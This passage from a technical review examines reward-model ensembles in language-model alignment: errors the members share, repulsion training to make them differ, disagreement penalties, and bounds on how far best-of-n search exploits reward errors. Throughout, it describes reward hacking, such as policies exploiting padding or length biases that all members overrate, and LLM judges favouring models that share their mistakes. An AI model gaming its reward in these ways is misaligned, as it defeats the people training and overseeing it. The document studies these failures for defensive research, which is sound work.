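| Some shared error becomes individual | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

If repulsion only makes the individual errors larger, disagreement quadruples and the mean becomes less accurate. If it also makes the members' individual errors sum to zero on every response, the mean improves slightly, but its error variance cannot fall below the shared 0.5. The equal and opposite forces in the earlier two-member example tend towards this case. The fourth ensemble is the dangerous one, because its mean has three and a half times the error variance of the plain ensemble's mean, while its disagreement is exactly the same as the plain ensemble's.

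The last row shows the outcome supporters of repulsion should hope for. Each member is as inaccurate as before, with a total error variance of 1, but the members share less of that error. This could happen if, for example, repulsion led some members to stop rewarding extra length while others kept rewarding it. Afrin and Shihab prove that when each member's error variance stays fixed, a lower correlation between the members' errors reduces their bound on what a search can exploit. Whether repulsion reduces the shared error in this way or only adds individual error on top of it is an empirical question.

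### Why the scores cannot reveal the shared part

Afrin and Shihab prove that $c$ cannot be estimated from the scores alone. Let $h(y)$ be any function that averages zero over the candidate responses. If the true quality were $q + h$ instead of $q$, and every member's error were smaller by $h$, no score would change, because each score is the sum of quality and error. The mean, the minimum, the disagreement and the correlations between members would also stay the same, although the shared error would be different.

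Suppose all five ensemble members score a padded answer 3 and a plain answer 2. Those scores may be correct, or the true values may be reversed, with every member overrating the padded answer by one point and underrating the plain one by one point. The ten scores are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which is true.

The proof applies to any set of scores, however the members were trained, so it also covers ensembles trained with repulsion. Detecting an error that all members share requires either evidence of quality from outside the ensemble or an assumption that ties the error to something observable.

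A gold reward model used as outside evidence also makes errors, and these enter the measured error of every ensemble member. Afrin and Shihab show that the result is indistinguishable from error the members share. If the gold model's errors had a variance of 0.4, the plain ensemble in the table would appear to have an error variance of 1.0 instead of 0.6, while its disagreement would stay at 0.4. Experiments that use a gold model can therefore overstate how much error the members share.

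Two gold models with independent errors would solve the problem, because the noise drops out of the covariance between the two sets of measured errors. Such pairs may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab scored the same responses with two reward models, one built on Llama and one on Mistral. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on math problems and -0.21 on open-ended prompts, where quality can't be checked exactly.

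### What best-of-n can exploit

Variance describes typical responses, but a search picks extreme ones. Afrin and Shihab therefore bound how far the ensemble overrates the winner of best-of-n. Let $z_k$ be the error of the mean score on the $k$-th of $n$ responses. They assume that these errors have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance $v$, which means that $\mathbb{E}[e^{t z_k}] \le e^{t^2 v/2}$ for every $t$. For any positive $t$, the largest error then satisfies

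$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big] \le \frac{1}{t}\log \sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t z_k}\big] \le \frac{\log n}{t} + \frac{t v}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\log n / v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2 v \log n}$. The winner's error cannot exceed the largest error, so this value also bounds the average overstatement of the winner's quality. The winner is worse than the best response in the sample by at most twice this bound on average.

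For the plain ensemble in the table, with $v = 0.6$, the bound on overstatement is 2.04 points at 32 samples, 2.88 at 1,000 and 3.63 at 60,000. Infinitely many members would reduce $v$ to 0.5, which would lower the 32-sample bound only to 1.86. Making the individual errors larger without making them cancel, as in the second row, raises the 32-sample bound to 2.50.

These are upper limits, and real losses can be much smaller. Afrin and Shihab simulated Gaussian errors for 120 combinations of ensemble size, error correlation and sample size. The average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12%.

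The assumption about the tails is a bigger limitation because it has to hold for every response the search reaches. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in gold reward to responses unlike the training data, where errors can be far larger than on ordinary responses. Afrin and Shihab extend their proof to searches that adapt to earlier scores, if the errors stay centred on zero and within the same tails at each step. They warn that repeated policy training can violate this condition, so the bound is a fair guide to moderate best-of-n sampling but probably too optimistic for reinforcement learning.

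### An audit of 31 panels

Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles of real reward models. They took five public reward models, three built on DeBERTa (a Microsoft language model), one on Gemma and one on Mistral, and formed all 31 possible panels of one to five members. SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter language model, wrote 32 answers to each of 320 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems whose answers a program can check. The researchers used 120 problems to fit the combining rules, 80 to estimate an upper limit on the error variance, and the remaining 120 for testing.

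Ensembling clearly reduced score inflation but improved the answers only modestly. The panel of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than its members did individually (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), a gain only just distinguishable from zero. It also overstated the score of the chosen answer by 0.107 less on the common scale (0.080 to 0.139).

The combining rule made almost no difference to quality. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 of the test problems, and the table shows for how many of those problems each rule picked a correct answer using all five ensemble members.

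| Rule | Correct answers chosen, of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation | 13 |
| Weights chosen to minimize error variance | 13 |

No rule differed from the plain mean by more than chance could explain. Even CARE, which tries to infer shared influences on the members from the pattern of their scores, did no better than the mean. The disagreement penalty solved one more problem than the mean but overestimated the answers it selected by a larger margin. Only the variance-minimizing weights avoided this larger overestimate.

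This is weak evidence about penalties in general. It comes from one task and from a generator that got only 3% of its answers right, so even a useful rule had few chances to help. Selecting from 32 answers is also mild optimization. Coste and colleagues found that their penalty improved little on the mean under best-of-n but did better in reinforcement learning. None of the five reward models was trained to differ from the others.

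### Adding members to a biased ensemble

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* reaches a similar conclusion about policies that optimize an ensemble's mean score under a KL penalty. Its third theorem assumes that the members are independent draws from all the training runs a developer might have carried out. As the number of members $J$ grows, the mean score approaches $\bar r$, the average score over all those possible runs, and the true reward of the optimized policy approaches that of a policy optimized for $\bar r$. The expected gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{J}$, so halving it takes four times as many members.

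A large enough ensemble therefore eliminates reward hacking if $\bar r$ equals the gold reward. Otherwise, adding members only makes optimization lead more reliably to the policy that exploits the shared bias. The paper offers this as an explanation for the failures that Eisenstein and colleagues observed, but it includes no ensemble experiments.

The theorem gives little practical guidance for an ensemble of five. It multiplies the gap by a constant that, in the worst case, is $e^{2R/\beta}/\beta$, where all rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$ and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this constant is about five billion.

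Its definition of $\bar r$ is more useful, because it shows that what counts as shared error depends on what varies between runs. If only the fine-tuning seed varies, $\bar r$ includes every quirk of the pretrained network, including the value biases that Christian and colleagues traced to particular base models. If pretraining also varies, some of those quirks average out.

The theorem does not cover repelled members because they are not independent draws. Repulsion could change the ensemble's average, for better or worse. But if it pushes members apart symmetrically, the average and the shared error stay roughly the same. Repulsion then does not improve the plain mean, and any benefit has to come from penalizing the extra disagreement.

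### How much error language models share

Several studies have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, and all found a large overlap. Most tested general models on questions with known answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about reward models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

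*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), also reports a trend with capability. The researchers measured how much more two models' answers agree than their accuracies alone would produce. Across 130 models, compared only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, this similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. The researchers also asked nine language models to grade other models' answers without a reference solution. All nine gave higher grades to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even when the researchers controlled for accuracy. If reward models behave this way, a policy that shares a base model with its ensemble would tend to make the mistakes that the ensemble's members overlook.

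These results come from models much weaker than current ones. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition math problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that they would all fail on only 2.1%.

Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often three or more models fail together. Suppose that three models each fail on half of all questions, and that any two of them fail independently. If the failures of all three are jointly independent, the models all fail together on an eighth of the questions. But if either exactly one model or all three fail on every question, the pairwise correlations are still zero and the joint failure rate is a quarter. If either none or exactly two fail on every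 question, the correlations are again zero, but the three never fail together. The kernel in function-space repulsion compares members two at a time, so making every pair less similar would not guarantee fewer errors common to all members.

A convenient way to express such overlap is the number of independent judges that would be worth as much as the actual panel. With $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, this effective number is

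$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}.$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. On RewardBench, a set of preference pairs used to test reward models, the effective number was 1.99.

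Using judges from different families did not solve the problem of shared errors. Kohli found that judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different ones, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93. Ambiguous items explain part of the overlap, but even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the effective number for all nine judges was only 2.67.

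Afrin and Shihab report a similar figure for actual reward models. One panel of four models from three families had an effective size of about 1.5 on each of two generators' responses. They measured errors against another reward model, so some of the apparent overlap may be noise in that model's scores. But an ordinary reward ensemble uses copies of a single pretrained network, so its members probably share more error than those of a panel drawn from several families.

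### When disagreement could still help

The formulas at the start of this section assume that shared and individual errors are independent. They may not be, since both could be large on responses unlike anything in the preference data. Disagreement would then be a useful, though indirect, warning of shared error, which would strengthen the case for penalising disagreement.

How strong the link must be follows from the penalized score, the mean minus $\lambda$ times the disagreement $s$. Ignore individual errors in the mean, and compare a good response $g$ with an overrated one $o$. The penalty makes the good response win when

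$$\lambda\,\big[s(o) - s(g)\big] \;>\; \big[c(o) - c(g)\big] - \big[q(g) - q(o)\big].$$

A disagreement penalty ranks a good response above an overrated one only if the extra penalty on the overrated response exceeds its lead in the mean score. Suppose the good response is worth 2 and all the ensemble members score it correctly, while the other is worth 1 and they all overrate it by 2. The overrated response leads by 3 to 2. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.5$, its disagreement must be more than 2 higher than the good response's for the penalty to reverse the ranking. Repulsion that adds 1.5 to the disagreement on both responses doesn't change the ranking, because it lowers both scores by the same amount.

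The dispute about repulsion is over whether it makes ensemble members disagree more about responses they all overrate than about good ones, and by enough to offset the overrating.

Bayesian inference gives a reason to expect this pattern. If the prior is right and the members are random draws from the posterior, the true reward function behaves like one more draw. For a response whose score has posterior variance $s_0^2$, the expected disagreement of $J$ members is $\frac{J-1}{J}s_0^2$, and the expected squared error of their mean is $\frac{J+1}{J}s_0^2$. For five members these are $0.8\,s_0^2$ and $1.2\,s_0^2$, so the expected squared error is one and a half times the expected disagreement on every response, familiar or not. A response with high disagreement therefore deserves less trust.

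The plain ensemble in the first table has the same ratio, 0.6 to 0.4, but the ratio no longer holds if only the individual errors grow. In this ideal case, repulsion improves the warning only where the plain members spread less than the posterior, and any spread beyond the posterior's is misleading. An average ratio of 1.5 is also not enough, because the condition applies to individual responses.

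A correct prior is the kind of additional assumption that the identification proof allows. Afrin and Shihab say that filtering by disagreement needs either an outside signal of error or a model that links disagreement to shared error. But we cannot confirm from the scores that the prior is correct. If it makes functions that reward padding far more probable than functions that do not, most draws from the posterior will agree that padding is good. Training with repulsion and a chosen prior therefore relies on the unconfirmed assumption that the members will disagree where they are collectively wrong.

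Kohli's data give some support to the idea that disagreement signals error. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Disagreement flagged about 250 of the panel's 280 errors, along with some 430 correct verdicts, but missed the 29 or so errors that were unanimous. These items were not chosen to fool the judges, whereas a policy trained against such a panel would be rewarded for finding more cases like those 29.

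In robotics, planners already use disagreement to avoid exploiting errors in a learned world model. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, a 2026 audit of such models, examined five predictors that differed only by seed. Their disagreement ranked their prediction errors well on behaviour close to what they were trained on, with a correlation of 0.678, but on data from random behaviour the correlation was 0.027, indistinguishable from zero. Combining disagreement with distance from the training data ranked the errors better than disagreement alone.

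In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested three predictors that had learned how a block moves when a robot pushes it in a simulated world. When the researchers made the floor slippery, the typical error in the block's predicted position grew 2.8-fold, while disagreement among the predictors fell by 23%. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's motion, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. The predictors had all learned to ignore how the block responded to earlier pushes, which would have shown that the floor was slippery. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble would not help, because evidence that every member ignores cannot make their predictions differ.

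That conclusion is well supported for members that differ only by seed, but the study did not test repulsion. The image features given to the predictors contained signs of the slippery floor, so repulsion on scenes with slippery floors might have pushed some members to use those signs as a way to make their predictions differ. It might equally have pushed them to differ in ways unrelated to friction.

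## Which outputs to push apart, and on which inputs

Whether repulsion targets the errors a policy would exploit depends on which outputs the developer compares and on which inputs. A bad choice can produce an ensemble with a large measured spread but the same weaknesses.

### Offsets, differences and scale

Preference data leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, so two members can differ by 3 on every response to a prompt and still rank the responses identically. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that such offsets make the median and minimum of several models' raw scores meaningless. For example, if one member's scores are all 10 points below the others', the minimum is that member's score.

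As the discussion of learner collusion showed, members can also satisfy repulsion on raw scores by adding offsets, so their outputs need to be compared in another way. The table gives the squared distance between a member that scores three responses 1, 0 and -1 and each of three other members, under four ways of comparing outputs. Centring subtracts each member's average over the three responses, and standardizing then divides by the standard deviation.

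| Other member's scores | Raw scores | All pairwise differences | Centred | Centred and standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2 (shifted by 3) | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 0, -3 (tripled) | 8 | 24 | 8 | 0 |
| -1, 0, 1 (reversed) | 8 | 24 | 8 | 12 |

By raw scores, the member with the same ranking looks more than three times as different as the one with the opposite ranking. A network can shift its scores this way by changing one bias in its scoring layer.

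Comparing score differences is equivalent to centring scores within each prompt, except that the kernel bandwidth changes. For $m$ responses to the same prompt, the squared distance between two ensemble members' scores, taken over all pairwise differences, is always $m$ times the squared distance between their centred scores. With two responses, the score difference is the margin that the preference loss already uses.

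If the disagreement penalty also uses centred scores, centring can shift disagreement about some responses onto the others. With two responses, each member's centred scores are equal and opposite, so the members' spread is the same on both and the penalty can't change which response ranks higher. With 16 responses, if the members disagree about only one, that response keeps 15/16 of the disagreement and each of the others gets 1/16. But if half of the 16 share an exploit, centring spreads the disagreement evenly over good and bad responses. Measuring every score from a fixed reference response avoids this, provided the members agree about the reference.

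Eisenstein and colleagues instead remove the offset during training, by adding a small multiple of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-))^2\big]$$

to the loss. Scores of 4 and 2 have the same margin as 1 and -1, but only the second pair sums to zero. The members' raw scores then become comparable, at least on the labelled prompts. On a repulsion prompt without labelled pairs, nothing directly stops the members from drifting apart by an offset. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, tried this penalty at weights of up to 0.1 and left it out of the default training. That is reasonable for a single model, whose offset does no harm, but it means that anyone who builds an ensemble from existing reward models should check their offsets first.

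Statisticians have another way to fix the constant. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) gives every competitor an artificial win and an artificial loss against a phantom whose strength is always 0. For a competitor of strength $\theta$, these games add $\rho\,[\theta - 2\log(1 + e^{\theta})]$ to the log-likelihood, where $\rho$ is their weight. Near $\theta = 0$ this is approximately a constant minus $\rho\theta^2/4$, so it also pulls the scores toward 0. In a reward model, the artificial games would need no annotator, so they could cover repulsion inputs as well as labelled pairs.

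Scale is a separate problem. In the table, tripling every score counts as much as reversing the ranking unless the scores are standardized first. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains coding agents partly on comparative judgements, standardizes Bradley-Terry scores within each task because scores from different tasks don't share a quality scale. This has a drawback for repulsion, because it gives scores of 0.01, 0 and -0.01 the same standardized values as scores of 1, 0 and -1. Members would then gain as much from reordering three responses with nearly equal scores as from reordering three with very different scores. Dividing all of a member's centred scores by one overall scale avoids this.

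Training can also limit the scale of the scores. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) penalize the sum of the scores in a batch, which discourages extreme values. A policy trained on the resulting reward model wrote answers 40% shorter on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, while its win rate rose by 7%. That is a good sign for limiting scores in general, but the method does not determine each prompt's constant offset, because offsets of +3 on one prompt and -3 on another cancel in the sum.

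### A worked example with quality and length

Suppose a reward model scores a response as $a \times \text{quality} + b \times \text{length}$, and that quality and length, measured in suitable units, are always equal in the training data. The data then determine only the sum $a + b$, say 1. A model with weights (1, 0), which rewards only quality, and a model with weights (0, 1), which rewards only length, fit the data equally well.

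In ordinary training, each gradient step changes both weights by the same amount because the two features are equal in every example, so the gap between $a$ and $b$ never changes. Members that start near zero therefore all end near (0.5, 0.5). Similarly, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, found that neural networks trained independently on a small classification task with three equally informative inputs all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three.

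The next table compares two plain members with a pair that repulsion has moved to (1, 0) and (0, 1). The last column is the separated pair's mean minus one standard deviation.

| Response | Quality | Length | Plain members | Separated members | Mean | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Padded | 0 | 4 | 2, 2 | 0, 4 | 2 | 0 |
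| Concise | 3 | 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2 | 1 |

The plain members all score the worthless padded response above the ordinary one. The separated members disagree about it, so the penalty exposes the exploit. Their mean score is still 2, so the repulsion would not have helped without a penalty.

The penalty also lowers the score of the concise response, which is the best of the three, because the separated members' standard deviation is half the absolute difference between quality and length. It therefore measures departure from the training pattern in either direction. A weaker penalty, with any weight between 0.25 and 0.5, can still rank the responses correctly, with the concise one first, the ordinary one second and the padded one last. But no weight could separate the padded response from one with quality 4 and length 0. The members would score that response 4 and 0, giving it the same mean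 and standard deviation as the padded one.

### Why the weights need a limit

The data doesn't stop the separated members from drifting past (1, 0) and (0, 1), because the weights $(0.5 + s,\ 0.5 - s)$ and their mirror image fit equally well for any $s$. Under kernel repulsion the drift would slow down but not end, and under a squared diversity term it would speed up. At $s = 10$, the two members score the padded response -38 and 42, and the concise one 22 and -18. Penalizing disagreement that large would prevent almost any change in style, good or bad.

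A limit on the norm solves the problem. The squared length of the weight vector is $0.5 + 2s^2$, so requiring it to be at most 1 stops the members exactly at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A Bayesian prior also limits the separation, but without a hard cutoff. If each weight has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, then once the data have fixed the sum, $s$ has a standard deviation of $\tau/\sqrt{2}$. A prior variance of 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 0.5, which matches the separated pair. A variance of 50 gives 5, which makes every warning ten times as strong. The preference data provide no basis for choosing between these variances, so the developer has to decide how much the members should disagree on unfamiliar responses.

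It also matters where the limit applies. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL term that ties a reward model's predictions to a prior, and proves that the loss then has a finite minimum instead of driving preference probabilities towards 1. This controls margins that grow because the labels all favour the same response. In the length example, though, the labelled margins are the same for every $s$, so penalties computed on training responses, including the two sum-to-zero penalties, would not keep $s$ from growing without limit. Only a limit on the weights, or on the scores of the repulsion inputs, can do that.

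### Repulsion on training inputs and on unlabelled ones

The same fact explains why training pairs make poor repulsion inputs. Members that fit the data all give identical scores on these pairs, so repulsion can separate them only by making some of them fit worse.

Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) tested this on image classifiers in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*. They froze a trained network, replaced its last layer with ten linear heads and trained the heads with the kernel repulsion described earlier. Each training step used 128 labelled images and 128 repulsion images. The table shows how well the heads' disagreement separated unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10 images; a score of 0.5 is chance.

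| Repulsion inputs | TinyImagenet | Places365 | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.899 |
| CIFAR-10 training images | 0.448 | 0.447 | 0.420 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.941 |
| TinyImagenet images | 0.904 | 0.916 | 0.942 |
| Training images in shuffled patches (Patches-32) | 0.864 | 0.847 | 0.908 |
| No heads: five full networks, no repulsion | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.942 |

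Repulsion on the training images made the heads disagree more about familiar images than unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what is needed to detect unfamiliar images. Repulsion on unlabelled images from other collections improved detection on every test set shown, even where the test images came from a different collection. Repulsion on images with shuffled patches, which destroys shapes but keeps colours and textures, gave mixed results.

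The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100, except that repulsion on pictures of textures lowered the detection of TinyImagenet from 0.825 to 0.793, though it raised the detection of textures from 0.856 to 0.971. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the unrepelled heads' accuracy in every case, including repulsion on the training images, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the failures.

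A reward ensemble should distinguish responses that divide annotators from responses that no annotator has seen. Another test by Steger and colleagues comes closer to this task. They trained heads on a mixture of clear and ambiguous handwritten digits, then measured how well disagreement among the heads separated the ambiguous digits from other kinds of image. The heads scored 0.962 without repulsion, 0.954 with repulsion on the training digits and 0.995 with repulsion on a related set that includes handwritten letters. Five full networks without repulsion scored 0.939.

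These results may partly explain why D'Angelo and Fortuin had trouble on CIFAR-10, since they also computed repulsion on training images. But the harm in their experiments was far milder, and Steger and colleagues changed the architecture as well as the inputs.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tested a diversity penalty on pairs of models that branched from one checkpoint. The penalty multiplied their spread by 2.3 to 2.7 at four model sizes, but it raised the members' individual losses enough to offset 93 to 106% of the benefit to their pooled predictions. Pairs trained from independent seeds had more spread and a lower pooled loss throughout. These results come from one checkpoint per size and concern prediction, not the detection of exploits, but they make it seem less likely that repulsion can replace independent training with less compute.

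Several methods derive repulsion inputs from the training data. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs each satellite image with a probability of 0.3, then trains the heads to classify the clear images correctly and to disagree about the blurred ones. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) encourages disagreement on training examples that the models find hard, and reports gains at ImageNet scale. The second approach looks risky for preference data, where the hard comparisons are often those on which people disagree, because repulsion on them would make label noise look like epistemic uncertainty.

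Repulsion would be most useful against exploits that nobody has thought of, and hand-made alterations to responses are unlikely to include those. For reward models, the obvious alteration is to pad a response without improving it, which breaks the link between length and quality. A developer who already knows that padding is an exploit can instead add labelled comparisons in which the padded answer loses.

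### Learning the other feature from unlabelled data

Two methods from 2022 address the situation in the length example. Both train classifiers on data in which two features predict the label equally well, then use unlabelled examples to make a second classifier rely on the feature that the first one doesn't use.

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains several heads on a shared network. Every head must classify the labelled data correctly, while a diversity term makes the heads' predictions on unlabelled data statistically independent. DivDis aims for independence rather than maximum disagreement because a classifier and its exact opposite disagree on every input while using the same feature. The method then selects one head using a few new labels, 16 in most of the experiments.

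One test used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. In the training images, every waterbird had a water background and every landbird had a land background. DivDis with two heads reached 82.4% accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately, compared with 34.8% for a plain ensemble of two. Using new labels to choose the better member of the plain ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, so the advantage came from training the heads to differ.

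Independence also removes the runaway in the length example. Consider two mirrored members with weights $(0.5 + s,\ 0.5 - s)$ and $(0.5 - s,\ 0.5 + s)$, and require their scores to be uncorrelated on the unlabelled responses. If quality and length vary equally there, with a correlation of $c$, the requirement gives

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{1 + c}{1 - c}.$$

When quality and length are uncorrelated, $s = 0.5$ and the members end up at (1, 0) and (0, 1) with no norm limit. At a correlation of 0.5, they end up at about (1.37, -0.37) and (-0.37, 1.37), so one member penalizes length and the other penalizes quality. At -0.5, they reach only about (0.79, 0.21) and (0.21, 0.79). The result therefore depends on how quality and length are correlated in the unlabelled responses.

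D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains complete models one after another. The first learns in the ordinary way. For two classes, the second must fit the labels while minimizing

$$-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big)$$

on each unlabelled example, where $p_i(y)$ is the probability that model $i$ gives to class $y$. The term in brackets is the probability that labels drawn from the two models differ. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that if two binary features predict the label perfectly and the first model uses one of them, the second will use the other, provided that the unlabelled data contain the combinations missing from the training data.

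The D-BAT results show how much those combinations matter. When each digit's colour matched its class during training, D-BAT raised the best model's accuracy on randomly coloured digits from 12.3% to 90.2%. A harder test joined each digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and only the photograph predicted the label in the test set. Ordinary training scored 50%, no better than chance. D-BAT reached 73.3% when the unlabelled images also showed cars and trucks, but only 58.0% when they showed other objects, such as frogs and cats. On a more ordinary dataset of household items, ensembles of two gained less than one percentage point.

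Pagliardini and colleagues also measured overconfidence, which is more relevant to a disagreement penalty. They trained ensembles of four models on half of the CIFAR-10 classes, used the other half as unlabelled data and tested on CIFAR-100. Plain ensembles made many of their predictions on CIFAR-100 images with a probability above 0.9, whereas most of D-BAT's predictions were below 0.7. Accuracy on the training classes fell from 92% to 91.2% with D-BAT.

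### Where later tests found limits

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied how often the two features agreed in the unlabelled data. D-BAT worked best when they always conflicted, and DivDis when they agreed half the time. At other rates of agreement, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and changing the diversity strength or adding members did not make up the loss. A developer who collects unlabelled responses has no direct way to know how often the features agree when one of them is an exploit that nobody has identified.

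The starting network mattered almost as much. Replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and no combination was best on both data sets tested. In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the training data fixed and built two sets of unlabelled images. With one set, D-BAT reached 89.2% accuracy using a simple fully connected network and 56.7% using a ResNet-18. With the other set, the fully connected network reached 55.4% and the ResNet-18 reached 77.0%. A single set of repulsion inputs is therefore unlikely to suit every reward model.

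They also prove that pairwise diversity guarantees very little. Take two unlabelled examples whose correct labels are both 1. The three wrong labellings are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Any two of these agree on at most one example, so they count as diverse, yet none is right on more than half the examples. In general, $2N - 1$ diverse classifiers can all do no better than chance on $N$ examples. Diversity helps only if the network already tends to learn sensible functions, which gives some support to the view that pretraining matters most.

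Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that two widely used losses for training classifiers to disagree can reach their optimum without maximizing the number of differing predictions. They note that D-BAT's loss has no guarantee either. They found more disagreement with their corrected loss in almost 80% of the cases they tested. A similar mismatch can occur in reward models, because the distance between scores can grow without changing the ranking of any two responses, as the tripled scores in the first table show.

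The large gains of DivDis and D-BAT also come from a single member that had learned the right feature, which the researchers identified with extra labels. A reward ensemble with a disagreement penalty needs something different, because it keeps all its members. Afrin and Shihab proved that the scores alone are not enough to identify the right member. A few human judgements on the most disputed responses could identify it. Gleave and Irving found no benefit from choosing which responses to label this way with plain reward ensembles, but members that rely on distinct features might do better.

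### Samples from the policy

Sampling the policy's own responses is the most direct way to reach exploits the developer has not foreseen. Early in optimization, these responses resemble the training data and do little to separate the ensemble members. Later they contain whatever the current reward overrates, so the developer would have to keep collecting new samples and updating the reward models.

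Repulsion on such samples could amplify existing differences, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agree less as reinforcement learning proceeds. On TL;DR, agreement fell most with a weak KL penalty. They did not push the models apart, however, so their experiment does not show whether repulsion would add disagreement on the overrated summaries.

Pagliardini and colleagues warn that their method fails when recognizing the unlabelled data is easier than learning a second feature. Similarly, a reward model pushed to disagree on policy samples could learn to recognize the policy's style and raise or lower all its scores for such text. Centring removes that shift if every response in the comparison comes from the policy, but not if some are human answers.

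Good responses are harder to handle because a policy that improves also moves away from the training data, as with the concise response in the example, and repulsion on its samples would push the members apart there too. Mixing in labelled comparisons of strong new responses would constrain the members where the policy has really improved, but it would require continued annotation.

### The cost of separate models, adapters and heads

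Joint training needs every member's output on the same repulsion inputs, so how the ensemble is built matters for the computing resources required. The table compares three ways to build five members from an eight-billion-parameter network whose final layer has 4,096 features.

| Construction | New weights per member | Passes through the network to score one response |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 8 billion | 5 |
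| Low-rank adapters of rank 16 | 0.8% of each adapted 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 5 |
| Linear heads | 4,097 | 1 |

At two bytes per weight, five full copies take up 80 gigabytes, not counting the gradients and optimizer data that training adds. With adapters, the ensemble members share one copy of the network, but each adapter changes the network's internal features, so each member still needs its own pass. Members that differ only in their heads share the pass too. Repulsion adds a second batch to every training step, which Lee and colleagues estimate roughly doubles the time and memory per step. Comparing the outputs adds almost no time or memory.

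Using heads also reduces training time. Ahmed and colleagues trained their three-headed reward model for one epoch, but trained each full model in the ensemble it matched for three.

But heads can only reweight features that the shared network provides. If the final layer of the network in the length example contained only the sum of quality and length, every head would be a multiple of that sum, and no repulsion input could produce a member that ignores length. Steger and colleagues call the general problem feature collapse, in which a network maps very different inputs to nearly the same features. They relied on architectures and training methods that reduce it. Reward training does little to keep two features apart when they always occur together.

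Adapters are a compromise because they can change the features without copying the network. Fu and Xue cite an earlier comparison in which adapter ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. But adapters that share a scoring head begin with identical outputs, because one of each adapter's two matrices normally starts at zero. The kernel's force between identical members is zero, so the adapters need some initial variety. Giving each one its own random head, as *RewardUQ* does, lets repulsion act from the first step.

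## Tests of reward models trained to differ

No published work appears to have trained a language reward model with function-space repulsion, let alone optimized a policy against one. The closest work is in other areas of reinforcement learning. *Diversify & Conquer* (2023) trains several classifier heads to agree with the labels on labelled states and to disagree with each other on other states, much as Lee and colleagues did with photographs. The algorithm treats disagreement as a sign that a state is unexplored and sends the agent there, whereas a disagreement penalty would keep a policy away. *CoinRun* (2023) learns several candidate rewards for a video game, to deal with agents that perform well in training but pursue the wrong goal in new levels. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several reward models and language models while generating a response, but leaves how to increase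 diversity among them to future work.

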